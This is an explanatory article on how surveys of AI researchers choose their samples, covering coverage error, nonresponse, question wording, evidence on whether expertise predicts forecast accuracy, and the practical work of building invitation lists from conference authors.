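# Who counts as an AI expert: choosing the sample in surveys of AI researchers

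## What a sampling frame is and which ones AI surveys have used

Surveys of AI experts ask people who work on artificial intelligence when machines will be able to do the work that people now do, how likely a very bad outcome is, and which risks deserve more attention. The earliest example that Müller and Bostrom (2016) list in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) knew of 19 surveys that had asked when human-level AI would arrive. The research project AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

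Nobody licenses AI researchers or keeps a register of them, as medical boards do for doctors. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that they had no ready list of AI researchers for their survey at University College London. Every survey team therefore makes a list or borrows one, and that choice limits whose beliefs the result can describe, although readers usually see the result presented as what "AI experts" believe.

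### The list and the people it stands for

A survey's *target population* is the group whose views the team wants to describe, and its *sampling frame* is the list, or the rule for making a list, from which the team invites people. If a team wants to know what AI researchers think and writes to everyone who published a paper last year at two large conferences, AI researchers are the target population and those conference authors are the sampling frame. Zhang and colleagues used a similar frame in 2019, when they wrote to all 2,652 authors who had published the year before at ICML and NeurIPS, two conferences described below.

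A list drawn from papers at selected conferences leaves out many AI researchers. Some published elsewhere that year, some had their papers rejected, and some worked on projects that produced no paper. Others work for companies that keep their results private. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article about the 2024 round on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the people who run ESPAI think researchers at frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) are probably underrepresented in the sample, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences used to build the list. Some researchers on the list also can't be reached by e-mail. For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found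 e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 1,607 bounced or failed.

The list also includes people who do not belong on it. A radiologist who supplied the scans for one paper is an author, and so is a student who wrote a single paper and left for a bank. Whether they count as AI researchers depends on how the team has defined its target population, which is a good reason to define it before collecting names. O'Donovan and colleagues drew authors from an online repository of papers and found 32 respondents who said their job did not involve AI at all. Teams also invite some people by mistake. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people answered the 2024 round of ESPAI and that the team then removed 23% of them for this reason, leaving 1,580.

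Survey researchers use the term *coverage error* for the error that arises when a list omits people in the target population or includes people outside it. For an average, the error from omission is *m* × *d*, where *m* is the share of the target population that the list omits and *d* is the difference between the average answer of the people on the list and that of the people it omits. If the two conferences miss one AI researcher in five, and those researchers expect some milestone ten years sooner than the rest, the survey's average will be 0.2 × 10 = 2 years too late. This error is the same whether 200 people answer or 20,000, because a bigger sample reduces only the random error that comes from hearing from some people on the list and not others.

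Some people receive the invitation but do not answer, which is called *nonresponse*. The same calculation applies, with *m* now the share of invited people who do not answer. That share is large in this field, at about 85% in ESPAI's 2023 round. If the forecasts of respondents and nonrespondents differed by two years on average, the result would be off by 1.7 years.

People who don't respond to a survey can distort its results in the same way as people missing from the sampling frame, but the survey team can do far more about nonrespondents. It has their names and addresses, so it can send reminders, offer money, or look up where they work and compare them with respondents. It can't make such comparisons for people whose names it never had. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents worked in universities more often than nonrespondents and had a lower h-index, a measure of how much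 others cite a researcher (an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). AI Impacts found that women responded to the 2023 round of its survey at about 66% of the overall rate.

Respondents can also skip individual questions, which survey researchers call *item nonresponse*. In the 2023 ESPAI, by AI Impacts' count, an average of 96% of the people who saw a regular question answered it. A question can still have far fewer answers than the survey has respondents, mainly because ESPAI puts most questions to a random fraction of respondents so that it can ask more questions in total. Critics have sometimes suspected a lot of item nonresponse because of these low counts.

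### Conferences, and the six that matter most here

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Its researchers usually publish their finished work in conference papers, whereas in most other sciences a conference talk is often a preview of a journal article. They submit complete papers some months before the conference, other researchers review them, and the conference publishes those it accepts. Researchers publish this way largely because conferences have fixed dates and decide within months, while a journal may take a year or longer, which is a long time in a fast-moving field. A list of last year's conference authors is therefore a fairly up-to-date list of people who do research.

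ESPAI has drawn on six venues since 2023:

- NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems
- ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning
- ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations
- AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence
- IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence
- JMLR, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, the only journal of the six

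NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR focus on machine learning. AAAI and IJCAI also cover older branches of AI, such as planning and logical reasoning. A list drawn from all six venues therefore reaches more kinds of specialist than a list from NeurIPS and ICML alone, which ESPAI used in its first two rounds.

Many authors at these venues are not professors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) includes a survey of people who reviewed papers for ICML 2026 or supervised the reviewing. Of those who answered the question about their doctorate, 36% did not have one. The survey did not sample from a list of authors, but 72% of the ordinary reviewers in it were also authors at the conference.

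### What the surveys ask

The ESPAI question that gets the most attention is when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) will be reached. ESPAI defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. It also tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption.

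Half of the respondents, chosen at random, say in how many years they would give HLMI a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, so that every respondent has a probability for every year, and then average the curves. The *50% year* of the combined forecast is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, and a respondent's 50% year is the year in which their own curve does.

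Different choices in this method give slightly different dates. Zhang and colleagues combine the curves by taking the median of the parameters that set their shape. For the 2016 answers, this gives a 50% year of 2058, compared with 2061 using ESPAI's averaging.

The wording of the question matters much more. ESPAI asks some respondents about HLMI and others about *full automation of labour*, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the 50% year was 2047 for all tasks (HLMI) and 2116 for all occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Portfolio gives 2042 and 2098 for 2024. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they note that the question about occupations comes after several others about particular jobs and lacks the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. Respondents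 were assigned to the questions at random, so differences between the two groups cannot account for the 69-year gap in 2023.

So two surveys are comparable only where their questions mean the same thing, and a shared abbreviation does not guarantee that. Müller and Bostrom, who introduced the term HLMI for their own survey, meant a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", which is a much lower bar than every task. Zhang and colleagues used the same letters for *human*-level machine intelligence and asked their new respondents when machines would collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Any trend in the 50% years across these three surveys therefore partly reflects changes in the definition.

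Some surveys do not ask for dates. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters and instead asked them, in an open question, what one thing about AI worries them most.

### Frames from 2009 to 2026

Conference authors are only one possible frame. The small surveys of 2009 and 2011 questioned attendees of meetings on general AI, and Müller and Bostrom added members of a Greek professional association and the 100 most cited authors. O'Donovan and colleagues used arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They also describe three other recent surveys. Bao and colleagues surveyed authors in Web of Science, a database of journal articles and other publications. Another survey sampled members of the association behind the AAAI conference, and the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed US "AI experts".

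Other teams choose their experts by role or standing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel of scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts that the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews of researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. *The AI expectations gap*, by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), compared the staff of one frontier company, Anthropic, with US adults.

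The figures in the last columns of the table are not strictly comparable, because teams count responses and invitations differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts gives 4% for the same survey, which is the rate when only the responses used in the analysis are counted. ESPAI's 15% for 2023 excludes dead addresses from the number of people invited; including them lowers the rate to just under 14%. The respondent count for 2016 comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. "About" marks a number of invitations calculated from a published response rate, and a dash marks a missing figure.

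| Year fielded | Frame | Invited | Answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | People at a conference on artificial general intelligence | – | 21 | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2011 | People at the Winter Intelligence Conference | about 85 | 35 | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2012–13 | Participants of meetings on AI theory and on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, the 100 most cited authors | 549 | 170 | Müller and Bostrom |
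| 2016 | ESPAI: authors at NeurIPS and ICML | – | 352 | AI Impacts |
| 2019–20 | All 2018 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2,652 | 524 (296 used in the forecasts) | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2022 | ESPAI: a random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | about 4,300 | 738 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2023 | ESPAI: 2022 authors at the six venues | 20,066 | 2,778 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2024 (June–July) | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, 2020 to early 2024 | 99,516 | 5,318 (4,260 analysed) | O'Donovan and colleagues |
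| 2024 (December) | ESPAI: 2023 authors at the six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | Portfolio |
| Published 2025 | Bao and colleagues: corresponding authors in Web of Science | about 29,000 | 2,352 | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Published 2025 | Members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | – | 475 | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Published 2025 | Pew Research Center: AI experts in the United States | – | 1,013 | O'Donovan and colleagues |
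| Since 2025, monthly | LEAP: highly cited scientists, economists, technical staff of frontier companies, policy experts | – | – | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* |
| Late 2025 | Delphi panel of researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists from 37 countries | – | 272 | IDM |
| October 2026 | Cybernews: researchers with papers or preprints on AI | – | 103 | Playtech |
| Published October 2026 | Anthropic staff, with US adults for comparison | – | – | Sacher and colleagues |

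## Deciding whose views the survey should report

A team that surveys AI experts may want to describe what researchers believe, get the most accurate forecast it can, or learn what people with inside knowledge of the newest systems think. These aims require different target populations.

### What the survey is for

If the aim is to describe opinion in the research community, the target population is everyone who does AI research, wherever the team draws the boundary. Each person counts equally, including those who have barely thought about the question and those who are bad at forecasting, because excluding them would make the description less accurate. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, gives an example in the AI Impacts FAQ of what such a survey can settle. It can test the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk from it, meaning human extinction or some similarly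 permanent disaster. If that assumption were true, the public could take comfort from it. Respondents need no forecasting skill to say whether they are worried.

The main danger for this kind of survey is nonresponse. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated its possible effect in the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 round. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to take part, the true share would be only about 20%. Christiano found such a large difference implausible, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI and the largest gaps in participation between groups, such as academics and company staff, were about 1.5 to one. A gap of that size, in either direction, could put the true share anywhere from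 30% to 50%.

A team that wants the most accurate forecast should ask the people who best predict this sort of thing, whether or not they represent any larger group. Some of them may never have trained a model. The team can give more weight to people with good forecasting records, and it doesn't need many respondents. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found that the average forecast of just five experts was much more accurate than a single expert's forecast.

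People with inside knowledge, mostly staff of frontier AI companies, are useful because they see what a new system does before outsiders can. A team that wants to learn from them is collecting testimony, so access matters more than sample size, and a dozen people who work on the newest model may be more informative than a thousand who have read about it. However, their average answer is a poor guide to opinion in the field, and knowing what a model can do now doesn't make someone good at predicting the economy of 2040.

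A list can suit one of these aims and fail another. Epoch AI, a research institute, scored the forecasts of 421 people who had taken an AI Digest survey on how AI would progress in 2025. The AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI, as ESPAI defines it, by 2030, whereas the 50% year among conference authors was 2042 in ESPAI's 2024 round. The list would therefore give a badly wrong picture of what AI researchers believe, but the group's median forecasts for technical progress in 2025 were rather good.

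### What "expert" can mean

Grace and colleagues write that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. An AI expert could have any of at least four kinds of knowledge, and few people have them all.

Technical skill is the ability to build AI systems and work out why they succeed or fail. A paper at a selective conference is decent evidence of it, although often only in one area of the field. Technical skill doesn't guarantee knowledge of current frontier systems, since an excellent theorist may know the newest models only as a user. Forecasting skill is the ability to give probabilities that match how often things happen, and the only real proof of it is a record of scored predictions. *Superforecasters* are people who made unusually accurate predictions in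 forecasting tournaments. Some people have thought hard about how advanced AI would affect jobs, governments and wars, which a machine learning researcher can go a whole career without doing.

Most conference authors have not studied those social effects closely. ESPAI asks respondents how much thought they have given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human ...", on a five-step scale from "very little" to "a great deal". According to AI Impacts, only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey defines as having had a particular interest in the subject.

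Their forecasts don't look settled either. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 ESPAI, the answers put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away when the question asked for years, and 34 years away when it asked for probabilities. Changing the format alone doubled the forecast wait. AI Impacts also points out that individual predictions vary so much that most must be fairly inaccurate, though this doesn't show whether the group's combined judgement is accurate.

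Limiting the survey to people who have thought about AI risk would change ESPAI's best-known result little. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of AI also had a median of 5%, and those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This agreement makes it unlikely that a few very worried respondents produced the result, but it doesn't show that 5% is correct. Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, suspected that many people write 5% when they mean "small chance, don't know".

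### Whether expertise makes forecasts more accurate

A team that wants accuracy would benefit from a visible sign of who will be accurate, such as seniority, reputation or work on the topic. Researchers have looked for such signs in several fields, and most of the obvious ones predicted accuracy poorly.

The largest test comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, and by 2003 he had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Collins describes the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the resulting book. For each question, such as whether a government would gain, keep or lose strength at the next election, the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes. Tetlock scored them on *calibration* (whether things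 they called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time) and *discrimination* (whether they gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what did not).

The experts barely beat a rule that gives each outcome one chance in three. They were no more accurate with more years of experience, or on questions in their own field. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events the experts were 90% confident in happened about 70% of the time. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that the more famous experts made worse forecasts. Collins singles out style of thinking as the useful marker of accuracy, since people who drew on many ideas and changed their minds did better than people who fitted everything to one big idea.

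The experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so some knowledge evidently helps a great deal, but beyond a certain point more of it stops helping. Collins also reports a defence of the experts by the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that hard questions with three sensible answers make random guessing look better than it is, because a guesser has no chance to say anything absurd.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested reputation directly in *Expert Status and Performance*, running six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and similar fields. After brief introductions, the participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do on a test. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed them and answered again. The participants agreed closely about who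 the experts were. Self-ratings and ratings by colleagues correlated at 0.85, and this held even where most participants were strangers.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. After the discussion, the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops, where a negative number means that higher-rated people came closer to the truth. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Five of the six correlations were negative, and their average was about −0.2. If that is the true correlation, higher-rated people were slightly more accurate, and ratings explain around 4% of the variation in accuracy. The questions were also about existing facts, where specialists should have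 more of an advantage than they do in predicting the future.

DellaVigna and Pope asked academics, mainly economists and psychologists, to predict how much effort online workers would put into a dull task under 15 different incentives, and 208 gave a full set of predictions. Academic rank, citations, field and having written a paper on the topic did not predict greater accuracy, although the academics had expected the highly cited among them to do better. Accuracy on a trial question did predict accuracy on the others. Experts who were 100 points closer on the trial question were, on average, 9 points closer on the rest, and for students and online workers the difference was 30 points. The average of all the forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

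One result favours people who have published. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports on 76 specialists who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The 54 who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than the 22 who had not, while title, age and employer made no clear difference to performance. This is mildly encouraging for surveys of conference authors, but it can't help a team choose among those authors, because all of them have published.

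The most likely reason for these weak results is a lack of feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that experience can provide accurate feedback only when the task is predictable. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and gets this feedback thousands of times, but someone who predicts that HLMI will arrive in 2047 will get one result, decades later, if at all. Larrick and Feiler also warn against identifying experts by their reputation or the quality of their reasoning, since an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently without making accurate predictions.

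### How forecasts about AI have scored

Until recently, nobody could say whether AI specialists were an exception to this pattern, because too few of their predictions could be checked. The best comparison now comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

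The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI. On the four questions about AI test results, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. One of these outcomes was an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025. The specialists had given it a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

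This is some evidence that knowing the field helps, but there were only four questions, and on all of them AI improved faster than most participants expected, so the group more optimistic about AI was bound to do better. On the green technology questions, optimism made the specialists less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50. Specialists also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, which has so far made their forecasts more accurate in AI.

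General forecasting skill has not been enough to predict AI progress well either. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had an average score of 0.701 in an AI tournament, compared with 2.17 on all the site's settled questions of the same numerical type (higher is better). They underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. Part of the gap may be because AI questions are harder.

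More recent forecasts no longer show superforecasters as the more cautious group. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, panellists forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert needs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The two groups nearly agreed on the end of 2026, forecasting 3.5 and 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so both groups had probably been too cautious again.

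The AI Digest's volunteers had a better year in 2025, at least on benchmarks. The figures below are Epoch AI's.

| What the forecast was about | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
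| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The volunteers' forecasts were close on two of the five benchmarks and 20 points too low on Cybench. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though few groups expected faster progress. Good judgement about what a model can do evidently doesn't carry over automatically to what customers will pay for it, which is a reason not to treat technical skill as expertise on the economic effects of AI. About 73% of the volunteers claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, but Epoch AI does not report whether they did better than the rest. It did find that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored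 about the same on the benchmark questions (p = 0.39, so chance could easily explain the small difference). A team could not have improved its forecast much by favouring either group.

These scores don't show whose long-run forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. A survey team that chooses whom to invite therefore also roughly determines the estimate of existential risk it will get, and it has no track record of long-run forecasts to justify the choice.

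For shorter-range forecasts, a team has more evidence to guide it. It should test people on questions that will soon have answers, because scores on real questions predict accuracy better than a CV does. It should also combine many forecasts, since the median forecast in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The team should then compare the result with a simple continuation of the current trend, which beat the individual forecasters and which the medians did not clearly beat.

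### The dispute over calling conference authors experts

A commenter called "lilly" objected under Grace's post that AI Impacts had surveyed such a broad group that it was "hard to imagine they're all actually 'experts'", let alone experts on the survey's questions. If almost anyone with a recent paper qualifies, calling the respondents experts gives the results an authority that most respondents would not claim for themselves.

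Christiano replied that the goal was to survey machine learning researchers, and that "expert" was never meant to imply special knowledge of risk. He thought typical researchers have not thought seriously about the effects of AI, but intuitively find a range of bad outcomes plausible. His reply answers the objection if the survey is meant to describe the field, but it is less helpful to a reader who sees the results in a headline about what "AI experts" predict. Grace and colleagues accurately call their respondents "AI authors" in the title of their paper, but they also call them "experts" in places in the text.

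In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace accepts that the guesses are probably not reliable forecasts but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, they disprove the claim that people who work in AI are unworried, which is a reason to investigate the risk properly. Second, decisions about AI rest on guesses whether or not anyone writes them down. A government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. Where no trustworthy model exists, Grace argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

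The argument about worry is sound, and it needs only a sample that represents researchers reasonably well. The argument about decisions is a claim about accuracy, so it depends on which other sources conference authors are compared with. They probably do know more than an official with no background in AI, and in the 2022 tournament informed people did far better than the public. But a government could also consult superforecasters or company staff, or use a trend line, and ESPAI does not show that conference authors would be more accurate than those sources. Grace does not claim that they would. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates, and says it is often better to respond with urgent, more dedicated analysis of the issues than to act on the exact figures.

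## Building a list from conference papers

Conferences publish the names of their authors, so anyone can start a list of AI researchers without asking permission. Turning the names into invitations takes more work, and a team loses people at every stage. The 2023 round of ESPAI is the best worked example because Grace and colleagues published how they looked for people and how many dropped out.

### From papers to invitations

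The team chooses venues and a publication year, then copies the authors' names from the papers and removes duplicates. The 2023 ESPAI's target population was everyone who had published in 2022 at any of the six venues. People who opened that survey had published at an average of 1.3 of the six. If that average held for the whole list of about 21,800 people, the list would have had more than 28,000 entries before duplicates were removed, even counting each person only once per venue.

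Removing duplicates can go wrong in two ways. If the team doesn't notice that "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith" are the same person, she gets two invitations and may answer twice. If it merges two people who share a name, one of them is left off the list. Wrong merges are probably most common among Chinese authors, because names with different Chinese characters are often spelled the same in English. E-mail addresses help to tell such people apart, so it makes sense to check for duplicates again once the team has collected the addresses.

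Finding email addresses is the most laborious step. Many machine learning papers print them, but some give only one author's address, and others use a shorthand that a program has to expand, such as three user names in brackets before a single university domain. ESPAI's team searched the papers, then other AI-related publications, then "elsewhere", and found an address for 92% of the names. The risk of finding the address of a different person with the same name grows as the search moves further from the original paper.

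The team then writes to everyone on the list. In 2023, people on ESPAI's list received an announcement in early October, an invitation some days later and at least four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. Each invitation contained a private link. With an open link, anyone who heard about the survey could answer, whether or not they were on the list. This is a concern for ESPAI. AI Impacts reports that a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received an invitation.

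A list also lets the team test ways of recruiting respondents on a random part of the sample. ESPAI offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those first offered nothing.

Smaller surveys often take shortcuts. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) describes a survey of authors from AAAI 2026 and CHI 2026, the main conference on how people use computers. The team collected names and addresses by hand and sent up to 500 invitations a day until it had more than 200 valid responses. Stopping at a target saves effort, but it favours people who answer quickly and, unless the order is random, those invited early. The team also excluded people in regions where its payment service could not deliver the $10 reward, which creates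 a coverage error if the survey is meant to describe authors everywhere. ESPAI had a similar payment problem, but it kept such people on the list and offered them a donation to charity instead.

### The losses in the 2023 round

| Stage | People remaining | Lost since the stage before | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 | – | – |
| E-mail address found | 20,066 | about 1,730 | 8% |
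| Address worked | 18,459 | 1,607 | 8% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 15,189 | 82% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 492 | 15% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 128 | 5% |

The people without a known address probably include many who have published little, since each paper is another chance for an address to appear. The failed addresses probably belong mostly to people who have moved since their paper came out, such as graduates whose university accounts have closed and staff who have changed employers. Missing and failed addresses therefore both tend to remove people early in their careers from the sample.

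This may not matter much for the headline forecast. Grace and colleagues found that respondents' time in the field had no significant effect on when they expected HLMI, but they compared four groups of only 36 to 65 people and could have missed a difference of several years. The two steps together removed about 15% of the names. If those people expected HLMI five years later than the rest, leaving them out would make the survey's average about nine months too early.

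The count of failed addresses is also a minimum, because it includes only failures that the mail system reported. An invitation that lands in a spam folder or an abandoned mailbox appears to have arrived. Some of the 15,189 people who never opened the survey probably never saw the invitation. They count as nonrespondents, but reminders to the same address won't reach them either.

The 82% who did not open the survey are by far the largest loss. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the nonrespondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of it.

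The response-rate gap for Asia is the easiest to turn into an estimate of bias, because respondents who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up about 39% of those whose HLMI forecasts the paper breaks down by region. Since they responded at 84% of the overall rate, their true share would be about 46%. Correcting for this seven-point shortfall would bring the forecast forward by roughly 0.07 × 11 = 0.8 years. This is only approximate, since the 50% year of an averaged curve is not an average of years, but it suggests that the imbalance is small next to the 17-year difference between ESPAI's two question formats.

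The survey's questions about human extinction could have put off some of the 492 people who opened it and left without answering, but many probably left before reaching any mention of extinction. AI Impacts points out that they could see only the first three pages before they had to answer something, and that only the third page mentions extinction.

Altogether, about one in eight of the people whose names the team collected answered the survey.

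### Choosing the venues

ESPAI's 2022 round invited a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, because the team had agreed to split the addresses it collected equally with another survey. This made the results less precise but did not bias them. Leaving out a whole conference could bias them, because its authors may have different specialities and opinions.

In the 2023 round, 3,270 people opened the survey, of whom 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 had not. The 2022 rule would have excluded the second group, 42% of the total, although Grace and colleagues found that the two groups held similar opinions. Of the 1,895, 529 had also published at one of the four added venues, so the groups would overlap more if the team had counted every venue where people published.

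Even six venues leave out the main specialist conferences on computer vision (such as CVPR), language (ACL and EMNLP) and robotics (ICRA). Some researchers who publish at these conferences also publish at NeurIPS or AAAI, so the list includes part of each speciality, but it could still miss a large group. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues of people who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Its target population was 6,323, equal to 29% of the names on ESPAI's 2023 list, although many people may be in both groups.

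ESPAI asks about robots but doesn't sample from robotics conferences. Its 39 tasks include folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set and installing the electrical wiring in a new house. About 250 randomly chosen respondents forecast each task, and most people who build robots for a living can be among them only if they also publish at one of the six venues. A team that wants an accurate forecast of when a robot will wire a house would need more roboticists. The gap may matter less when describing the whole field, because respondents from ESPAI's old and new venues gave similar answers, which suggests that specialities disagree only modestly. However, none of the added venues specialises in robotics.

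Survey teams should state which tracks they used as well as which venues. Conferences also hold workshops, which usually accept papers more readily, and some have special tracks, such as ICML 2026's track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. A list that includes workshop papers will have more students and draw on more unfinished work than one restricted to the main conference, though teams using either list could truthfully say they surveyed "ICML authors".

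Each added venue also brings in people whose work is further from the core of AI, or who have passed a less demanding review, so the team has to decide where to stop. ESPAI calls its six venues "top-tier". Few researchers would dispute that label, but it is a judgement about prestige. Good researchers in less prestigious places, or in specialities with their own conferences, may have little reason to publish at those venues.

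### Sampling authors or sampling papers

A team that can't invite everyone has to sample either authors or papers, and the choice can change the result considerably.

Suppose a small field consists of Professor Lee and five students, and has published five papers, each written by Lee and a different student. If the survey team lists each person once and draws a name at random, everyone has a one-in-six chance of being chosen. If it draws a paper at random and then one of that paper's two authors, Lee has a one-in-two chance, five times each student's one-in-ten chance.

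Now suppose Lee expects HLMI in 10 years and every student expects it in 30. The average for the six people is (10 + 5 × 30) / 6, or about 27 years. Sampling papers would give an average of 20 years, even with a larger sample, because Lee provides half of the answers.

If the team knows how many papers each person wrote, it can easily correct the average by weighting each person's answers by one divided by that number. Lee's answers then count for a fifth as much as a student's, and the weighted average returns to 27 years. The weights must match the way the team drew the sample. For instance, if the team picks only one author from each paper, it must also adjust for the number of authors, since each author on a ten-author paper had a smaller chance of being picked than each author on a two-author paper.

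Sampling papers is the right method for questions about the field's published work, such as how it was done or how much of it used a certain model. For opinions, a list of authors, like the one ESPAI uses, is better because each researcher should count once.

Listing everyone once still doesn't give all active researchers the same chance of an invitation, because only people who published in the chosen year are on the list. If papers arrive at random times, someone who averages one paper every three years at the chosen venues will appear on a one-year list about 28% of the time. Someone who averages two a year will appear about 86% of the time, or roughly three times as often. A three-year window would raise these figures to 63% and nearly 100%, which is much fairer to people who publish less often, but it would also bring in more people who have since left research and more addresses that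 no longer work.

### What one paper shows

ESPAI requires only one paper, with any number of co-authors. A first-year doctoral student who ran some of the experiments gets the same invitation as the head of the laboratory, and their answers count equally.

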